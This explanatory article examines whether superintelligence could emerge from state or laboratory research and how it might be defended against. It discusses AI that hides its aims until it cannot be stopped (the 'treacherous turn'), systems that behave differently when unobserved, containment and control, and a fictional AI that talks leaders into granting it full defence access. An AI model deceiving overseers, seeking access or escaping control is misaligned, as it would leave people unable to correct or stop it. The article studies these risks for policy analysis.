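# Whether superintelligence could emerge from military or scientific research, and whether defence against it is possible

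## What superintelligence means and what a defence would have to do

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including strategy, persuasion and research. Since the 1950s mathematicians and philosophers, and more recently military writers, have asked whether a weapons programme or a research laboratory might produce it, and whether anyone could then defend against it. They disagree about how far off it is, and some doubt that it will ever come. Governments have to choose policies while this disagreement continues, and much of the public argument is confused from the start because people use the same few words for very different machines.

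### AI, AGI and "super intelligence"

"Artificial intelligence" is the loosest of these terms. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reproduces an early use, in the proposal for a 1956 summer study at Dartmouth College. The plan was for ten men to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts and "improve themselves", so self-improvement was a goal from the start. US law now defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, a definition that includes spam filters.

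Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. *AGI Background* (2024), by the Millennium Project, a futures research group, uses a common three-part scheme that places AGI between narrow AI and superintelligence. But Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, uses AGI and superintelligence to mean the same thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that some eminent computer scientists think text-generating models have already reached AGI. A forecast of "AGI within ten years" is therefore of little use unless the forecaster defines AGI.

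The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). In it, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland discussed how self-replicating factories and artificial general intelligence might upset the balance between nuclear powers. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace people wherever industry or an army needs human intelligence. The phrase did not catch on. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a book title, and his former employee Shane Legg suggested the same phrase. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel writes that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and he asks readers to send him any earlier example. Gubrud was probably first, since nobody has produced an older text, but the words are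 ordinary enough that somebody may have combined them before him.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump complicated the term further by ordering federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term by pointing to the existing statute on AI, so it covers the same technologies as before, including spam filters. That meaning may change, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

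The Pentagon provides the best example of the confusion this can cause. On 13 November 2026 it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure decisive military superiority. The office kept its existing programmes and contracts, and UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, relaying the trade publication Breaking Defense, adds that systems of the older, hypothetical sort do not exist. The two-word form is a government label that implies nothing about ability. The single word still means a machine beyond human intellect, and anyone who knew only that meaning would take the new name as an announcement that the United States had, or nearly had,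 such a machine.

### Good's argument

The fear of superintelligence owes much to one short argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good was chief statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War, according to a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced by Bookmate. In 1951 Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces a first version of Good's argument to 1959, but the famous version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* points out that Good's acknowledgements thank a typist at IDA, almost certainly the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the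 US military.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it.
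4. The improved machine would be a better designer again, and the step repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation often circulates without that clause, as it does in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. But the clause makes the happy outcome depend on human control, and relies on the machine to explain how to achieve it. Even so, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

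Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, and step 3 yields one improvement. Step 4 is more doubtful because it needs sizeable improvements to keep coming. If each new machine improved on its parent by only half as much as the parent had improved on the one before, capability would level off at a modest ceiling. Recursive improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. It becomes an explosion only if each gain arrives faster than the last, which the four steps don't guarantee. Design is also only part of the work, because somebody has to make the chips, supply the electricity and run the experiments.

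Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* lists this forecast among the failures. His argument does not depend on a date, so the error does not refute it, but for the same reason it cannot predict when such a machine will be built.

### The case that humans could not counter it

Two books carry the argument from "much cleverer than us" to "impossible to stop": Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They differ in tone and in confidence. Put together, their reasoning comes to roughly this:

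1. *Speed.* Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, so a superintelligence could work through in hours a problem that takes people months.
2. *Copying.* One trained system can become thousands, wherever there are computers to run them.
3. *Skill.* It would break into computer systems, and persuade or deceive people, better than any human expert.
4. *Concealment.* While it was still weak enough to stop, it would behave as its makers wished, and it would act against them only once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".
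5. *Sufficiency.* An opponent with these four advantages defeats any response humans can organise.

The first four are empirical claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The claims about speed and copying already hold for ordinary software. Zweibelson imagines a system that writes a doctoral thesis in a month and then runs as a thousand copies. If a student needs four years, one copy does the work of 48 students and a thousand copies do the work of 48,000. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because every copy needs hardware and power, and fast thinking does not speed up a chemical reaction or the building of a factory.

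Premise 3 is partly true by definition, since if superintelligence means far exceeding people at persuasion, it will persuade better than they do. It is still unknown how much that advantage would achieve. There may or may not be something a voice on a screen could say to make a careful guard open a door, or a flaw in a well-built computer system for a better hacker to find. Researchers can measure persuasion and hacking in existing models, but they cannot measure either skill beyond the human range until a system exceeds that range.

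Concealment is the hardest premise to test. Each time researchers catch a system behaving differently when it appears to be unobserved, they have evidence for the premise. Finding no such cases is much weaker evidence against it, since a harmless system and a perfect deceiver would both produce that result.

Premise 5 is a judgement about strategy, and no experiment can settle it in advance. Zweibelson considers the objection that people could starve a rogue system of power and resources, and dismisses it as hope carried over from older strategies. That seems fair once copies are running on machines nobody has identified. Before then, switching the system off would work if anyone knew to do it. A good deal of the "no defence" argument therefore depends on premise 4. If developers could reliably detect a dangerous system while it was still confined to their own computers, its later speed and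 skill would matter much less.

### Two different dangers

Speed, copying and skill would make a superintelligence powerful whether or not it obeyed its makers. One danger is therefore that its makers control it and use it against everybody else. This could give them a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all others. In this case the makers would be the ones hiding the system, and the ordinary secrecy of a weapons programme would be enough.

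Gubrud considered this case in 1997 and doubted that any nation would gain such a lead. He argued that nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack for a long time, that politicians would be reluctant to strike first, and that rivals would be rushing to catch up. But he also thought that fear of a decisive lead would be enough to start an arms race, whether or not the lead was attainable. His doubts rely on the assumption that a leader would be only a few years ahead. An intelligence explosion would weaken that assumption, because a few months at the right moment might then matter as much as several years in an ordinary race.

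The other danger is a superintelligence that nobody controls. "Rogue AI" usually means a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The usual suspected cause is misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers meant it to pursue. Such a system could be dangerous without hating humans. The Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) saw the danger in indifference, because a machine might use the scarce resources humans need to live for something else.

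Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones, everyone will die. Engineers today train a model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can read the model's aims off those numbers. These methods could change, and Yudkowsky and Soares would then need a new argument for their conclusion.

Work on one danger can make the other worse. A technique that made AI dependably obedient would reduce the second danger, but it would leave the first unchanged or even increase it, because a dependable weapon is more tempting. A government that hurries to avoid falling behind has less time for testing, which raises the odds of losing control. Zweibelson opens with a fictional example set in 2030. An American system urges the country's leaders to give it full access to their defences, claiming that only it can stop its Chinese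 counterpart. It gets the access, the two systems fight, and within hours nearly all advanced technology is useless. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates how easily one danger could lead to the other.

### Four kinds of defence

Prevention means stopping anyone from building superintelligence. It is the only defence that does not have to address the five premises, because the opponent they describe would never exist. But a single determined builder would defeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless favour prevention and call for an international ban. Gubrud, who wanted verified arms control, conceded that it would take unprecedented cooperation and restraint. Negotiators would also have to define what they were banning, because "super intelligence" as Washington currently uses the term would include spam filters.

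Containment means letting the system run while keeping it from affecting anything outside a boundary its operators set. Under premise 3, both the software and the people at the terminal have to maintain that boundary. This is hard to reconcile with using the system, which is useful only if its answers get out, because every answer crosses the boundary. Whether anyone could prove in advance that the boundary will hold is partly a mathematical question. Containment would not help against the first danger, because the owners would let the system out on purpose.

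A third approach accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to limit the damage. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a modest example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which requires agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks. Hardening works against both dangers, and defenders do not need to know who or what is attacking. How far it can go depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or protecting is easier for the same effort. That balance probably differs between a computer network and a city's water supply, for example. Even a balance that favours defence may not be enough if the attacker needs to succeed only once.

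Finally, deterrence works on people, by having one state threaten to retaliate if another builds or uses a superintelligence. When a government controls the machine, this resembles existing forms of deterrence, because the government has territory, weapons and leaders to lose. If nobody controls the machine, deterrence can only work beforehand, on its builders, because it is hard to say what one would threaten afterwards. The threatening state must also know that a project exists and roughly how far along it is, which the builders have strong reasons to hide.

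## State projects, from DARPA's Strategic Computing to the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

Between 1983 and 1993, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, spent about a billion dollars on Strategic Computing, a programme to build computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason somewhat as people do. This "machine intelligence" was closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and DARPA's first uses for it were specific military tasks. The programme left a detailed record of what can happen when a government tries to develop such machines on a schedule.

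### What DARPA wanted

In its 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, DARPA said it wanted computers that could adapt to enemy tactics by themselves. The plan gave the example of a radar used to track attacking aircraft in a recent conflict. The enemy owned the same model, and its pilots approached in groups of four, then split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but programmers at home needed several days to write it and get it to the field. DARPA also expected that defence against nuclear missiles would require reactions so fast that people would have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

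The Strategic Computing plan put the cost of its first five years at about $600 million. The final bill was $1,000,417,775.68, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but later stopped paying for it, and the historians never got all the records they had asked for, so their account is independent but incomplete.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured Strategic Computing as a pyramid. Better chips would make better computers possible, better computers would run better AI software, and machine intelligence would emerge at the top. He did not want to promise particular products because he thought research was too unpredictable. His superior, Robert Cooper, had to sell the programme to Congress and the armed services, and he insisted on products with dates. The published plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's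 timetable. Congress, worried about Japan, which had announced a national AI project, funded the programme.

### What the three applications delivered

DARPA paid the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle for the army. It was supposed to drive itself using cameras and a map. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Computers in 1983 managed 30 to 40 million, so the vehicle needed one at least 250 times as fast that took up no more than 15 cubic feet. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country by a route it chose itself, which Roland and Shiman call a first for any autonomous vehicle. By that November it could reach 20 km/h on a road and steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. The army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.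 DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

The air force was to get the Pilot's Associate, an assistant made of five cooperating "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They would plan missions, assess threats, suggest tactics, monitor the aircraft's equipment and talk to the pilot. The contractors produced some useful components, but DARPA cancelled the project before they completed the assistant.

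The naval battle management project went best. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, an expert system called FRESH tracked which ships were ready and helped assign them. By 1987 it took 90 minutes to do tasks that usually took the staff 15 hours. Naval officers tested each version in a room near the working headquarters, using the same data the headquarters received, and the developers corrected the system as they went.

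A related system sailed on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. Its developers, at Carnegie Mellon University, had no security clearances, so the navy removed all classified data each time it sent the software back to them. They had to guess what information the system would need and fill it with invented facts. Secrecy made the work noticeably harder even on a small project with a friendly customer.

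### Why the programme fell short

Roland and Shiman blame a failure to connect the programme's parts. DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible, so the applications had to begin with existing technology. Martin Marietta's engineers had to give public demonstrations on fixed dates, and they avoided the universities' newer, riskier methods because a failure in front of the press would have been embarrassing. Nearly all the founders had left by the end of 1985, and their successors tried one management scheme after another. Budget cuts followed, and President Reagan made them worse for Strategic Computing by exempting his missile defence programme.

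Better management would not have solved everything, though. Researchers had hoped to write a general expert system that would work in any field and a vision program that would work in any surroundings, but they managed neither. As late as 1991, the Carnegie Mellon team concluded that no single perception system could handle even every kind of road.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, thought AI lacked the necessary ideas. If you don't have the idea, he said, "you can't create it by a crash program". He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. By 1989 he had cut the office's budget for AI and robotics from $47 million to under $31 million. DARPA gradually turned to fast general-purpose computers instead, and the programme ended, almost unnoticed, in June 1993.

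How bad this result was depends on what one expected. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, Gwern calls the results mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web in the same years with virtually no financial support. In the programme's favour, Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that logistics software called DART helped so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. They present this only as something people say, and it is convenient for DARPA, so I would not give it much weight.

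Their comparison with the Apollo moon landings is more useful. Apollo's engineers already had the components they needed or knew they could develop them, so more money could speed up any part that fell behind. Strategic Computing depended on inventions that nobody had made and that could not be scheduled. If larger versions of present methods are enough to build superintelligence, a rich government can speed up the work, as with Apollo. But if some idea is still missing, a state project might buy a great deal of computing without producing superintelligence.

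### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

Supporters of a new state project mostly believe that larger versions of present methods will be enough. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre "somewhere around 26/27" and officials would begin to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected the response to improving AI systems to follow the history of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard and a few other physicists raised the alarm early and were ridiculed, then experiments convinced most of their colleagues, and the government acted only after that. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner thought the state would absorb the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028.

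That date has not arrived, so the forecast is still open. In late 2026 the laboratories remain private companies.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea within months. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations, the first of which was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reports that the Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description fits the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence, so Congress might fund one and unexpectedly get the other.

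Despite its name, the proposal was mainly about procurement. The Commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon priority rating so that suppliers would fill those companies' orders first. It did not propose a secret research site or set a budget. Two of its members were still pressing for the project in a February 2025 interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). By then, the new Trump administration preferred to intervene little in the industry.

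*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that spending will keep rising steeply, that this will be enough for AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military power, but denies that a state takeover follows. Electricity and computing also transformed war, and no government built either of them in a single secret project. One reader answered that those industries had no choke point. An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large and conspicuous plant can make, and the reader thought that the giant computer clusters used to train AI are a similar choke point. This seems right for as long as the best models need the largest clusters, which would change if somebody found a way to train them cheaply.

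### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original project. President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He directed the department to join its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models on scientific data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The intended fields include nuclear fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors.

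In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific challenges. The order also required a first working demonstration on at least one challenge within 270 days, by late August 2026.

None of this amounts to a race to AGI. The order does not mention superintelligence, it leaves the companies independent, and it could not provide new money, which only Congress can do. But a platform where AI agents carry out research could allow recursive improvement if the agents worked on AI itself, and semiconductors and computing are closely related to AI research.

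### How large a state project could be

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large an AI project the United States could mount with a full national effort. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, and neither recommended nor predicted such a project. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output, a share that would now be $122 billion a year. NASA's peak during Apollo was about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports Aschenbrenner's figure for Apollo as 0.4 per cent, probably because he counts only the moon programme, while Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending.

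The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps in it, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. Starting from $244 billion a year for three years, the calculation is:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30 per cent more computing every year. The number of seconds is the length of a 100-day training run. The 0.4 allows for chips that reach only 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, and the final 2 reflects less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

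Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies. This gave them hardware equal to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, and 500 times that of the largest model known when they wrote.

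The two approaches give similar results because the government would spend roughly what the industry would have spent anyway. Most of the gain would come from putting everyone's chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho think this alone would bring progress forward by about a year.

Electricity is the other constraint. Berg and Ho put the demand at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They think the government could supply this by using gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 and giving the project priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Their estimate may be too low. If the chips were actual H100s running at full power, they would draw about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho reach 7.4 by assuming that newer chips use less energy and that utilisation is 40 per cent, but a chip that does 40 per cent of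 its possible arithmetic usually draws well over 40 per cent of its maximum power.

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The hypothetical project would need nearly eight times as much power. It would also need time for the smaller test runs that developers make before a big one. A war over Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, could prompt the project but also cut off its supplies. The estimate assumed three years of purchases, and nobody has begun, so the end of 2027 is no longer realistic unless the government took over chips that companies already own. The estimate also covers only the amount of computation, and nobody knows whether a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be superintelligent.

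### Whether a state could hide it

A project of this size could not hide its buildings. All the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, which satellites can detect, and several gigawatts require power lines, gas pipelines and cooling equipment on the scale of a city. Epoch AI, a small research group, compiles its ranking of data centres largely from satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements, and a foreign intelligence service can do better. A purchase of millions of chips would also show up in Nvidia's accounts or in shortages for other buyers.

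A data centre's purpose is much easier to hide. From above, one that trains a secret model looks like one that serves customers. A government could rent or requisition part of a commercial site, pay through an existing contract and swear a few hundred people to secrecy. Rivals would know about the site and its approximate power, but not what was running there. A smaller project would be even easier to hide, and it might be enough if its researchers had found more efficient methods, or had stolen a finished model and only needed to improve it.

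The original Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt both that a large state project would stay secret and that it would be discovered. The government hid it from most Americans, although it employed well over 100,000 people, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Without help from spies, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded in 1942 that the work had become secret, because American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. The same clue would be less useful now, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. People are probably still the weakest point in a project's secrecy. Few researchers can train a leading model, and if many of them changed jobs at once and went quiet, their former colleagues would notice.

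So a rival government would probably learn that a large project was under way, but not how far it had got. Without knowing that, it might assume the worst and consider sabotage.

### What the Pentagon does in 2026

The Pentagon buys access to the most capable models from the companies that build them. In July 2025 its AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these could reach $800 million, less than one per cent of the cost of a single year of the project that Berg and Ho describe. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. Companies also supply versions of their models for classified networks.

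Much more money goes to autonomous weapons. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including drones and unmanned ships. These successors to DARPA's white vehicle pose their own dangers, but a drone doesn't need general intelligence to find its target after losing its radio link. Buying thousands of these drones doesn't bring anyone much closer to a machine that can do research.

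There is no public evidence that the Pentagon is training its own frontier model, and a dispute with a supplier in early 2026 is fairly good evidence that it is not. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. If the Pentagon had an equally good model of its own, it would have had less reason to fight over Anthropic's terms.

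The government's known hardware is also small compared with that of private companies. El Capitan, which the Livermore laboratory uses for nuclear weapons work, became the world's fastest supercomputer in the Top500 ranking of November 2024. It draws about 30 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what Colossus 2 draws. The Department of Energy has announced a larger machine for AI, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even if each chip does the work of two or three H100s, Solstice would have only about one per cent of the 27 million H100 equivalents in the Epoch estimate. A classified programme could exist without appearing in these figures, but to train frontier models it would need private companies' chips, and probably their staff. Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, but the committee's job is to plan rather than to build systems.

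### Arguments for and against a single project

Supporters of a centralized project most often cite security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and that the country cannot leave things as they are. The public cannot check the claim of infiltration. A weaker version is easier to accept. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. The government could provide that help while the companies stayed private, by vetting staff, guarding buildings and sharing intelligence. Putting everything in one project would also give foreign spies a single target, and vetting could still miss a spy, as it missed Klaus Fuchs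 in the Manhattan Project.

Supporters also hope a single national project would be more cautious than competing companies, since it would have no domestic rival to give it a reason to cut testing short. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise, but sets out how it might do so more safely. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to forbid a new training run. Staff could stop the work in an emergency, and anyone with doubts about safety could send a representative to argue the case anonymously. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever computing had grown by a set factor. OpenAI's rules at the time called for new tests at each doubling of effective computing, a measure that also counts improvements in method. On raw computing alone, the 500-fold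 jump in the Epoch estimate is about nine doublings, so a project that made the jump in one run would miss about eight chances to test the model along the way.

These safeguards would be hard to enforce, because a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would be reluctant to stop when a board was worried. A national project might also convince China that it needed one, turning a race between companies into a race between states. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the leaders to keep open the option of giving up the race, and to decide in advance what they would do with a decisive advantage. According to the paper, they should use it without violence, leave rivals their sovereignty and avoid provoking them to attack, though this may be impossible.

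The third issue is who would control the result. A company that built a superintelligence would answer to its owners and, in principle, to the law. A state project would give control to people who already command an army and a police force. Aschenbrenner still prefers the state because, in a line Dubach quotes, American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". They have, but they depend on legislators and judges knowing what the government is doing. As a senator, Harry Truman asked about the Manhattan Project's unexplained spending, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman then served as vice president for 82 days, but learned about the bomb only after Roosevelt died and he became president. Congress could require reports in the law that created a new project, but it would have to do so at the start, while most of its members still knew about the project.

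## AI laboratories that use AI to do their own research

A company that owns a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, could also try to reach superintelligence through recursive improvement, by having the model do the research for its successor. It would not need to persuade Congress or build a secret site. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are handing more of their research to their own models and publish figures about it, so outsiders can examine this route more closely than a classified project.

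### Which steps AI has taken over

AI researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it on many chips, diagnose crashes and decide what the results mean. AI has taken over some of these steps much faster than others.

Coding has changed most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

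AI also does more of the work of running experiments. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally take two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where specialists help with failing experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them.

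People still choose the research questions. At OpenAI, staff set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. When the company sorted the output of its coding agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, by phase of research, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total in August 2026.

Anthropic sees the same gap internally but doubts that it matters much. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. On this view, an AI that never learned to choose good questions could still speed up most of the research. The speedup would be limited, though, because people would have to choose and check everything, and they would soon be the slowest part of the process.

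### A model of the feedback

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works only if sizeable improvements keep coming. Economists express this condition using a number, *r*, which is how many times software ability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software ability is how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, so if it doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers.

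Suppose that AI does all the research and that nobody adds any hardware.

1. Each doubling of software ability doubles the amount of research done per month.
2. Ideas get harder to find. To double ability once more, the total effort to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. The AI researchers do this work twice as fast as before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

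If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

| *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time to become 32 times as able |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |
| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 20 months |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, so progress gradually slows even though AI is doing all the work. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last, so any number of doublings takes less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months, in total.

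Taken literally, the last result means infinite ability in under two and a half years, which is impossible. Chips have a maximum speed, and some problems have to be solved in order, so r must drop below 1 at some point. We cannot tell from the model whether that would happen just above human ability or far above it.

*r* also doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is at the start. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the threshold to a stability boundary to make this point. Progress becomes self-reinforcing when each gain in research ability adds more to future research than the growing difficulty takes away, whatever the system's level of intelligence at that point. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold with a system that didn't look especially impressive, or stay below it with a highly intelligent one.

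### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent attempt to apply this reasoning to real laboratories. It concludes from preliminary evidence that such an explosion is possible. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that would profit from the technology, but they are also well placed to know how far it has advanced.

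The paper bases *r* on earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the results and assumed a first doubling of 4.5 months. In their calculation, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

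The evidence for this is thin. For two of the three areas, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90 per cent likely includes values of *r* below 1, and in one case it goes down to 0.38. Their data also come from years when laboratories were buying far more chips every year, so some of the apparent improvement in software may be due to more hardware. If so, *r* would be lower with fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

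The 17-month figure also depends on how much the rate of discovery rises when the number of researchers doubles. In the model above, the rate exactly doubles. Chan and colleagues use a more general model, and the averages they use imply that the rate is multiplied by about 2.6. This is surprising, since their paper also says that extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. If the rate only doubled, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the doubt about whether *r* is above 1 matters more.

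Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The comparison assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and no such AI exists yet.

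### Limits from computing and slow experiments

Twenty million researchers would all need the same chips for their experiments. Experiments already use most of a laboratory's computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. It used most of the rest for experiments.

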